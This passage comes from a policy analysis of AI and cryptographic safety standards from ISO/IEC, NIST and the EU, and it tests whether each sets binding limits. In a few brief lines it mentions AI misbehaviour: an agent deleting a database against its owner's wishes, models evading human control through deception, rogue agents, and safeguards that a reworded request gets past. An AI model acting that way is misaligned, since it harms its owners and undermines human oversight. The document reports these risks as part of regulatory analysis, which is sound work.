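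Direct evidence on 42001 is scarce. Nobody appears to have compared AI incidents at certified companies with those at similar uncertified ones. This would be difficult because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, and a certificate that covers one department is little evidence about the others. Roberts and Ziosi's interviews suggest there were also few certified companies to study.

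The published criticism rests mainly on argument. In *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, Sankaran (2025) compared ISO's AI standards with the laws of several countries and judged that voluntary standards fall short where enforcement is weak, citing Colorado as an example. He recommended compulsory risk audits. He rated how well the standards fit each legal system but did not measure whether companies that follow them behave better.

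The researchers David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly a thousand Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, an older management standard for quality. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales grew faster. They were also slightly more likely to report no injuries to staff, but their total injury costs were no lower. This suggests that a management standard can improve a business without doing much to reduce a harm that it does not specifically limit.

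Anthropic announced its 42001 certification in January 2025. It had published its own thresholds for dangerous model capabilities in 2023, before 42001 existed. 42001 did not require those thresholds, and the company could change them and keep its certificate if it followed its own procedures. The certificate gives customers reasonable evidence that such procedures exist, but no evidence about where the thresholds lie.

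European standards bodies have since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, as the Slovenian edition shows (SIST, *Information technology*, 2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the standards being drafted to support the EU's AI Act. The list includes a separate standard for quality management but not 42001.

### ISO and IEC on the four-part test

| Requirement | Names a harm | Limit the maker cannot choose | Check | Fails a wanted product |
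|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure limits (IEC 61508) | Yes | Yes, if a regulator, buyer or industry standard sets the level | Calculation and assessment | Yes |
| Software techniques (IEC 61508) | Yes | Partly, since makers can justify alternatives | Assessor's review | Sometimes |
| AI management system (42001) | The organisation identifies it | No | Audit of the organisation | No |
| Risk and impact guidance (23894, 42005) | In general terms | No | No | No |
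| Functional safety and AI (TR 5469) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Functional safety and AI (TS 22440 drafts) | Yes | Possibly, through the SILs | Not settled | Not yet in force |
| Robustness by formal methods (24029-2) | In part | No | Mathematical proof | No |

IEC 61508's limits on hardware failure are a demanding safety requirement when someone other than the owner or maker sets the safety integrity level. None of SC 42's published documents on AI meets all four conditions, and the best known, ISO/IEC 42001, is designed to let each organisation set its own limit.

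The strictest limit on AI in this group comes from the scope of IEC 61508. If the new edition keeps its draft scope, a maker will be unable to claim that a Class III neural network conforms to Part 1 as the software of a safety function, however well it performs in demonstrations. Some makers would like to sell neural networks for that use. The limit protects people only in industries that insist on IEC 61508, and only from the physical harms that functional safety covers. It does not affect companies that sell general-purpose chatbots, because they have no reason to claim a SIL.

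## NIST: tested cryptography and voluntary AI guidance

NIST is a measurement agency. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and much of its work is still making sure that a gram or a volt is the same in every laboratory. For example, it sells jars of peanut butter whose composition its chemists have measured, so that food laboratories can check their instruments against them, but it does not decide how much fat peanut butter may contain.

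People must follow NIST's documents only when a law or contract requires it. An act of Congress requires federal agencies to follow NIST's Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) on computer security. American defence contractors' contracts require them to follow NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information.

### Choosing a cipher in public

In 1977 the agency adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed with private advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. Critics complained from the start that its 56-bit key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

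NIST had already begun looking for a replacement, and this time it held an open competition. In 1997 it asked for ciphers that supported keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits and could be used worldwide without royalties. NIST published the fifteen designs that qualified and invited cryptographers to break them. Audience members worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, on the day its designers presented it.

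In 1999 NIST narrowed the candidates to five, including entries from IBM and RSA Laboratories. It compared their speed on devices from smart cards to large computers, while cryptographers kept trying to break them. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael had also come first in an informal poll at the last conference. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), FIPS 197, in November 2001.

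Commercial rivalry delayed agreement in the IETF groups that Simcoe studied, but in NIST's cipher competition it produced free testing, because every team had a reason to find flaws in the others' ciphers. Losing companies also had no vote they could use to delay the result.

AES with a 128-bit key encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptographers measure its safety margin by how many rounds they can break. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, improved an attack on seven rounds that had stood since 2013. The improved attack is still far from practical because it requires the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, and it leaves three rounds unbroken.

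### Encryption for the age of quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break RSA and the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, so NIST called for replacements in December 2016. It accepted 69 of the 82 designs submitted. After several rounds of public review, it chose four in July 2022, including Kyber, a method for agreeing on keys. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM, which is based on Kyber, and ML-DSA, which is based on a related design for digital signatures. Some companies adopted Kyber before it was standardized. The Hacker News reported in May 2024 that Zoom was already using it to encrypt meetings.

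Other designs failed late in the process. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was a finalist when Ward Beullens showed in 2022 that a laptop could recover one of its keys in a weekend. Months later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering as a further option, in about an hour on a single processor core. The attacks came before NIST had standardized either design, but after years of expert scrutiny, so a few years without a successful attack is weak evidence that a design is secure.

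AI now does some of this work. HAWK is a candidate in a later NIST call for signature schemes, and no deployed system used it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had recovered working signing keys for a small challenge version of HAWK in a few hours on one server.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA hide a secret in equations that contain small errors. Suppose the secret is the pair 3 and 5, and each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. Twice the first number plus four times the second is 26, which leaves 9, but the owner publishes 10. Six times the first plus the second is 23, which leaves 6, but the owner publishes 5. If the published answers were exact, anybody could find the secret with school algebra. Nobody knows a practical way to find it when there are hundreds of unknowns and every equation contains an error.

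To keep keys short, both standards build their equations in a regular pattern. Anthropic's AI exploited that pattern in an attack the company published on 30 November 2026. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that as each patterned block of equations gets larger, the number of operations the attack needs on a quantum computer grows much more slowly than experts had expected. But the two standards keep the blocks at a fixed size and add more of them to gain strength. Against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and older attacks need far fewer operations than the new one.

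Three days later NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security" of its standards. It urged organisations to move faster to the new encryption. It also urged cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI analysis tools are improving so fast. The outside panel also recommended continuing the move.

This review was quick, partly because cryptographers measure attacks the same way, by the number of operations needed. It was also an easy case. A harder one would be an attack within a few powers of ten of being practical, which would force NIST to decide whether to withdraw a standard while agencies were hurrying to adopt it. CIRG expects the attack to improve, and it strongly recommended standardising more systems built on different mathematics. NIST has started to do this. Its third standard does not use lattices, and neither does HQC,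 which it selected in 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM.

### FIPS 140: laboratories and certificates

A sound cipher is no use in a badly built product. FIPS 140 sets requirements for cryptographic modules, the chips, devices or pieces of software that do the encrypting. It has four levels, each adding to the one below:

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms that work correctly, in ordinary commercial hardware or software |
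| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, such as a broken seal, and a check on the operator's role |
| 3 | Erasure of keys when somebody opens the casing, and a check on who the operator is |
| 4 | Detection of tampering from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes most of its text from a joint ISO and IEC standard, so the organisations that published 42001's rules for managers can also write strict rules for hardware.

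A company that wants a certificate pays a laboratory accredited by NIST. The laboratory runs the module on inputs whose correct outputs are known, examines the design and tries to defeat the physical protection. It sends its report to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which run the scheme together. Their reviewers question the laboratory and, if satisfied, issue a certificate that covers only the version tested.

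Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive unclassified information must use validated modules. NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unprotected. The rule gives companies a strong reason to have their modules tested. By NIST's count, laboratories found security flaws in about half of the first 164 modules.

The certificate covers only what lies inside the module's boundary. In 2010 the German security company SySS examined USB sticks from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim that held Level 2 certificates. A program on the user's computer, outside the boundary, checked the password and then sent the stick the same unlocking message every time. An attacker who sent that message could read the files without the password, even though the encryption was fine.

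Validation is also slow. A certificate applies to one version, so a company that fixes a bug may have to rejoin the queue, and an agency may have to choose between the fixed version and the certified one. CyberScoop reported that NIST had lost staff and that an official thought the queue would be much shorter if they had stayed. NIST published a status report on automating validation in September 2025.

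### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys. In June 2006 NIST approved four random number generators in a document it later renumbered SP 800-90A. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was far slower than the others and relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, whose origin NIST did not explain.

A small example shows why this mattered. A generator uses two public numbers, 5 and 17, and has a secret state of 6. It outputs the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8, and then replaces its state with the remainder of 17⁶ divided by 23, which is 12. The two public numbers are related, because 17 is the remainder of 5⁷ divided by 23. Whoever chose them and kept the 7 can raise the output, 8, to the power 7, divide by 23 and get the remainder 12, which is the generator's next state. That person can then predict every later output,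 though the numbers look ordinary to anyone without the 7.

The real generator used curve points instead of powers and dropped 16 bits of each output. An attacker who knew the hidden number could try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits.

The NSA had proposed the design to an American banking standards committee, from which NIST took it. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who was working on the draft, where the second point came from. Johnson replied that the NSA had rejected generating it openly and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In 2005 two cryptographers at Certicom applied for a patent that described the trapdoor and ways to avoid it. In 2006 academics showed that the generator's outputs were not quite random. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a conference how someone who knew a hidden number could predict the generator's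 output.

NIST kept the generator. An appendix allowed makers to produce their own points, but a product had to use the published points to get FIPS 140 validation. Makers who took the safer option therefore could not sell their products to agencies as validated. The validation system, which worked well for AES, in this case required the suspicious part of the design.

In September 2013 newspapers reported, from Edward Snowden's documents, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the generator from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final version without it in June 2015. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in an RSA product. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA holds the hidden number. But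 researchers found that an intruder had altered Juniper's firewall software in 2012, replacing one of the points in its version of the generator, which showed that the danger was real.

NIST asked a panel of outside experts what had gone wrong. The panel reported in 2014 that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA, and advised it to hire more cryptographers and feel free to reject the NSA's advice. In 2016 NIST published rules for developing its cryptographic standards, in which it committed to openness, public comment and disclosure of the NSA's contributions. These changes are sensible, but the law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

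The generator had also gone through public comment, but it faced no competing designs, and the agency could dismiss the warnings it received without giving a reason.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress told NIST in an act that took effect in 2021 to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published it in January 2023. It groups its advice under four functions:

- **Govern:** assign responsibility and set policies.
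- **Map:** work out what the system is for and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide what to do about those risks, and act.

One entry under the framework's Measure function calls for an organisation to demonstrate that a system is safe, that it can fail safely and that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. The entry sets no fixed level of safety, because the framework explicitly leaves the tolerance to the organisation or its regulators. A careless organisation can therefore follow the framework by setting a high tolerance, as it can with ISO/IEC 42001.

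NIST did this because Congress had asked for voluntary guidance that would suit every industry, and because nobody has a shared measure of how safe an AI system is, whereas cryptographers can compare any two ciphers by the work needed to break them. But like SC 42, NIST also left out grades that a regulator could have chosen from, such as the four levels of FIPS 140.

Akto, a security company, points out that the framework predates the common use of AI agents that operate other software, and that it deals mostly with risks in a model's outputs.

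### The draft on misuse, AI 800-1

The US AI Safety Institute, set up inside NIST after the first international AI safety summit in 2023, wrote guidance on the most capable models. The second public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), covers deliberate misuse, such as asking a model for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

The draft sets seven objectives. A developer should identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose these practices. The list is far more specific than the general framework, and separate appendices apply it to chemical, biological and cyber risks. But developers follow the practices in whatever way "they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risk. If tests showed that a model gave a novice substantial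 help with a pathogen, the developer would decide whether that risk was acceptable.

NIST acknowledged that developers may lack experts on weapons, that they cannot safely imitate a real terrorist, and that a result on one task may reveal little about another. Safeguards are also often brittle, since a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when somebody rewords it. These are good reasons not to set a numerical threshold in 2025, but weaker reasons for having no firm duty, because a rule could require outside testers without setting a passing score.

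The draft also excludes accidental harm, such as an AI agent deleting a database against its owner's wishes. The guidance is about people who misuse a model, although the definition of powerful models that NIST borrowed mentions evading human control through deception. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on the draft until 15 March 2025.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

By then the government had changed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the new name dropped the word "safety" and quoted Lutnick's promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The promise could change little, since the institute's guidance was voluntary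 and its main document was a draft. Carvao (2025), a researcher at Harvard, found the announcement somewhat contradictory because it also promised to uphold national security standards. He read it as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

The next change was only to CAISI's name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Its central instruction, quoted in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026), is that the executive branch use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". On recent NIST pages, "SI system" therefore means any AI system, whatever its capability. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

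NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include writing guidelines on the security of AI systems, helping industry develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements. The centre also tests models. ExecutiveGov reported that it had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing and research related to national security. Such tests can find a dangerous ability before the public does, but the companies have no published limit to meet. The centre is also drafting guidance on running evaluations, including SP 2400-801, on which NIST is taking comments until February 2027.

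### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched its programme on agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives three aims: that people adopt agents with confidence, that agents act securely for their users, and that agents work together across the digital world. NIST warns that without reliability and interoperability, the market will fragment and adoption will stall.

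NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the work in three parts. In the first, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to use in its own standards, while supporting American leadership in international bodies. In the second, which concerns open protocols, NIST looks for barriers to interoperability and the National Science Foundation funds security work on open-source projects. The third is research into how agents prove their identity, along with security evaluations that could inform protocol designers and help customers compare products.

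NIST began by asking for comments on agent security and on a paper about identity and authorisation, then planned listening sessions on what holds back adoption in particular industries. Its published work on agents since then consists of explanation and advice:

- In August, Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argued on NIST's blog that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the series in October.
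- Also in October, NIST and two other agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to reporting, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.
- In November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December.

Interoperability and adoption come first. The launch announcement does not contain the word "safety", and it treats security mainly as something customers need before they will buy. That is a legitimate reason to work on security, and the same argument helped to sell encryption, but it works less well for harm to people who are not customers, like those in the car in front of the lorry. The incident practices come closest to addressing such harm, but they mostly cover what to do after an agent has gone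 wrong.

Agent identity may turn out to be the most useful part for safety, because a server can't refuse an unauthorized €900 booking unless it can tell which agent is making it and what the user has allowed.

### NIST on the four-part test

| Requirement | Names a harm | Limit the maker cannot choose | Check | Fails a wanted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved algorithms (AES, ML-KEM) | Yes | Yes | Known-answer tests | Yes, for sales to federal agencies |
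| Module security (FIPS 140) | Yes | Yes, once the buyer sets the level | Accredited laboratory and government review | Yes, for sales to federal agencies |
| Dual_EC_DRBG (2006 to 2014) | Yes | Yes, the fixed points | Laboratory, for validated products | Yes, including safer ones |
| AI Risk Management Framework | In general terms | No | No | No |
| Misuse guidance (AI 800-1 draft) | Yes | No | No | No |
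| Agent initiative, so far | In part | No | No | No |

NIST's cryptographic standards are demanding safety requirements, enforced through federal purchasing. A company may sell its own secret cipher to anyone except the federal government, but the government is too large a customer for most makers of security products to ignore.

Dual_EC_DRBG also meets the four conditions. It was a fixed rule with a proper check, and it kept safer versions out of validated products. The strictness made the mistake worse, because few people would have used such a slow generator if it had been voluntary. An equally strict limit on AI models could also make a mistake worse if a flawed test became compulsory and developers had no approved way to use a better one.

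NIST's AI documents carry no such danger, because no developer can fail them.

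## How AI safety rules become binding, through standards and around them

NIST's encryption rules have force because the federal government won't buy products that break them. The European Union instead controls access to its market. Makers may not sell a product there unless they can show that it meets EU law, and following a European standard is usually the easiest way to do so. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses this method.

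### From a law to a presumption

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, dates the method to 1985. Until then EU laws had tried to specify products in detail, and member states could take years to agree on one of them. Legislators now state the aim and leave the detail to standards bodies. Toys are a simple example:

1. The European Parliament and the Council pass a law that states essential requirements. One is that a toy for children under three must have no parts that they could swallow or inhale.
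2. The European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a standard that makers can test against. The organisations may decline.
3. A committee writes a draft, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on it. For small parts, the standard uses a cylinder about as wide as a young child's throat. If a part fits inside it, the toy fails.
4. The Commission compares the text with its request and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is now a harmonised standard.
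5. From then on, national authorities must presume that a toy meeting the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

A toy maker can ignore the standard and prove its toy is safe another way, but then it has to persuade the authorities itself. The authorities can also overturn the presumption with evidence that a particular toy is dangerous.

The cylinder meets all four conditions of the test: it addresses choking, the maker cannot change its size, anyone can repeat the check, and it fails toys that makers want to sell. The European route can therefore produce demanding safety requirements.

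The Commission sometimes uses the fourth step to tighten a weak text. In January 2025 it cited EN 18031, a series of cybersecurity standards for radio equipment such as connected cameras. Some clauses allowed makers to let users go without a password. The Commission restricted the citation so that products using this option get no presumption of conformity. According to a Spanish government guide, makers can avoid an outside assessment on this point by giving up the option.

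### Two court rulings

The EU Court of Justice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards in James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swells when exposed to air and water, and the floors heaved and cracked. The builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs and sued. The contract required stone that met the Irish version of a harmonised standard, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret a text written by a private association.

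In *James Elliott* (2016) the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards. It held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law because the Commission requests it, supervises the work and gives it legal effect by citing it. But the Court also held that the presumption of conformity does not decide a contract dispute between two companies. A hospital could therefore still sue the provider of a faulty diagnostic system, even if the provider had followed every AI standard.

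If standards are part of the law, people have a strong claim to read them, yet standards bodies earn much of their income by selling copies. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on products that release nickel onto the skin. The Commission refused to protect commercial interests, and the Court annulled that refusal in March 2024. In a later decision on other standards, the European Commission (2024) acknowledged that the Court had found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

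Anyone can now ask the Commission for a harmonised AI standard and expect to get it. The ruling does not require CEN to put its catalogue online for free, and it does not decide whether the standards bodies hold copyright in the texts.

### The AI Act's first standard

Most of the AI Act's detailed rules apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps to decide who gets a loan. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for the systems themselves: risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to have a quality management system.

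EN 18286 covers Article 17. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274 gave it legal effect on 14 October. The standard also includes procedures for monitoring a system after sale (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73). The requirements in Articles 9 to 15 still have no harmonised standard, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, that the standard "changes everything" is an overstatement.

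ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when the European committee began this work, and adopting it would have been quicker. But Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that in May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, indicated that 42001 did not fully match the final Act. One obstacle was that 42001 lets an organisation select its own controls from a list, while a harmonised standard, Leon Smith explains, may not leave such decisions to the provider's discretion. ETUC (2024) told its members that the European committee also declined that year to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

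Auditors also check different things under the two standards, according to *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation by auditors from the British standards body BSI. An auditor working to 42001 checks whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, while one working to EN 18286 checks whether the provider's procedures keep each of a defined set of AI systems in line with the Act, from first design to retirement. Article 17 requires procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities and for communicating with them, and 42001 covers neither.

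EN 18286 also defines "quality" as meeting the law's requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ordinary quality management defines it as the degree to which a product meets the needs of customers and other interested parties. A recruitment tool that satisfies employers but unlawfully rejects disabled applicants would be a poor product under EN 18286. The definition therefore takes account of people affected by the tool who did not buy it.

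The standard has much less effect on systems that are not high-risk. Naderi and colleagues reviewed it clause by clause for providers of such systems and found that about 47% of it could be assessed as written, 37% needed reinterpretation, and the remaining 16%, its regulatory core, lost its content. They warn that without clear declarations, a certificate for such a provider would be close to "an empty statement".

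For most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may choose to do the same if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has approved. A weak standard would therefore set low requirements for biometric systems and also let their providers avoid outside assessment.

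### Limits that the provider sets

EN 18286 contains no pass limit for AI systems. Naderi and colleagues point out that it is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product. The October 2025 draft, which the Slovenian standards body SIST issued for comment, is 55 pages long, and its clause on verification and validation takes up about one page.

The Act itself leaves numerical thresholds to providers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 9 requires providers to test a system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, notes that the Act gives no number for "appropriate" and that providers must derive one from the harm that errors would cause.

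The provider must also print the accuracy figure in the instructions for use. Although the provider picks the figure, this is stricter than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, because an inspector can test the product against the printed figure and a customer can complain if the product falls short.

Choosing a limit is harder than it looks, even for a committee that wants one. Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs through a sorting tool, and 1,000 of them are suitable. Three tools give these results:

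| Tool | Suitable people rejected | Unsuitable people passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which rejects everybody | 1,000 | 0 | 90% |
| B | 400 | 400 | 92% |
| C | 100 | 1,100 | 88% |

A rule requiring 90% accuracy would admit A, which is useless, and B, which turns away 40% of the suitable applicants. It would exclude C, which turns away only 10%. A limit on the share of suitable applicants rejected would admit C and exclude A and B, but an employer using C would have to interview 2,000 people to find 900 suitable ones. The committee also has to decide whose applications to test on, since a tool can do well overall and badly for older applicants. These are decisions about who bears the consequences of errors, and engineers have no special authority to make them.

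A committee can make such decisions for a single product, as the toy committee did with its cylinder, but the European AI drafts are much broader. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft on accuracy contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is not specific to any sector. One accuracy figure could not suit both a tumour detector and an exam marker. The draft on computer vision, which national bodies have had for comment since March 2026, is a test method in the terms used for sunscreen. It covers how to choose, carry out and interpret evaluation methods, according to the online catalogue iTeh Standards.

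The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has the best chance of constraining providers, because Article 9 of the Act requires them to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level. Companies can't exclude those risks as they can under ISO/IEC 42001, where the risks considered may be to the organisation itself. However, the provider is the first to judge what is acceptable under the Act, and the authorities do so only afterwards.

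Standards for particular products could more easily set numerical limits. The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act calls on the Commission to request standards that combine the AI rules with existing product laws, such as those on machinery. Committees in those fields already use the failure limits of IEC 61508.

### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The standards bodies missed its first deadline, April 2025, and its second, August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, 15 months after the first deadline. In late October 2026 the other standards were still in development.

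Much of the delay came before the project for EN 18286 was approved. Leon Smith's timeline shows that the committee approved it in October 2024, 17 months after the request, and finished 21 months later. Some of the wait for approval was reasonable, because legislators were still changing the Act until 2024.

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the remaining drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* is dated May 2026. The logging draft, *prEN 18229-1*, reached its public enquiry on 28 May 2026 instead of the planned 12 February 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue.

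| Subject | AI Act article | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Adopted in July, cited in October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| Data (prEN 18283 and 18284) | 10 | In development |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 | Entered enquiry in May 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-2 and -3) | 13, 14 | In development |
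| Accuracy and robustness (later parts of prEN 18229) | 15 | In development |
| Evaluation of computer vision (prEN 18281) | 15 | Entered enquiry in March 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | In development |

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took an exceptional step to speed up their work. A late draft that is approved at enquiry can skip the final vote, which saves months, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If a national body objects that a draft lacks a limit, the standard may therefore be published without one, and the body may have to wait for a revision. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up the whole standardisation system (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

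Delays in producing standards led the EU to amend its AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It moved the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as shown in a table by the law firm Arthur Cox. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users or improves performance.

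Lorry makers in the earlier example saved money every year that their committee failed to agree. The AI Act was supposed to remove that incentive by applying on a fixed date, with or without standards. The postponement partly restored it, because the next committee that falls behind will know that the deadline can move. There is no evidence that companies slowed the work on purpose, and many wanted the standards because complying without them is expensive.

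The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if standards are late or inadequate, and these carry the same presumption of conformity, but the legislators preferred to wait for the standards instead.

The same amendment bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, even though no harmonised standard was in place first. It covers systems built for the purpose, and also general systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

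### American routes

The United States has no general equivalent of the presumption of conformity. An agency can write a standard into a regulation, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with IEEE 603. Congress can also make a standard compulsory by law, as it did in 2008 with ASTM F963, a private toy-safety standard. Either way, a regulator must have power over the product, and no federal agency licenses general-purpose AI models.

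Purchasing rules can make a standard binding without a regulator, as they did with FIPS 140 for encryption. An agency could refuse to buy any model that scored below a stated level on a named safety test, but it would first need a test good enough to use.

Courts can also make a precaution compulsory after the fact. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a sensible device. By the same reasoning, a court could hold an AI developer liable even if it had followed every published standard.

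Some states instead protect companies that follow a recognized framework. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through internal review can avoid liability if it substantially follows NIST's AI risk framework. The framework sets no fixed limit on risk, so the law rewards companies for having a risk-management process.

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it identifies potentially catastrophic abilities, what thresholds it uses and how it reduces the risks. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, and the industry's agreed best practices, into the framework.

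The clause requires developers to describe their use of standards, but not to conform to any. A developer could write that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its staff and no standard to test its models. Still, if a recognised body published a strict evaluation protocol, every large developer would have to explain publicly whether and how it had used it, which would make the protocol awkward to ignore.

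California's SB 53 holds companies to limits that they choose and can revise. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. That is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The EU's Code of Practice

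Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. But the Commission has not asked for any standards on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

A Code of Practice fills part of the gap. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote it in under a year, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. No national bodies voted on it, and no company had a veto. The Commission published the final text in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

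The safety chapter goes further than any AI standard from ISO, IEEE or NIST. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, an alignment risk in which people can no longer direct or shut down a model. Before releasing a model, signatories must decide whether each risk is acceptable, and they must not release it if any risk is unacceptable.

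Each company sets its own tiers of dangerous ability and explains why it considers the risk at each tier tolerable. One company may draw the line at models that can help a novice make a known pathogen, and another at models that can help a trained biologist make a new one.

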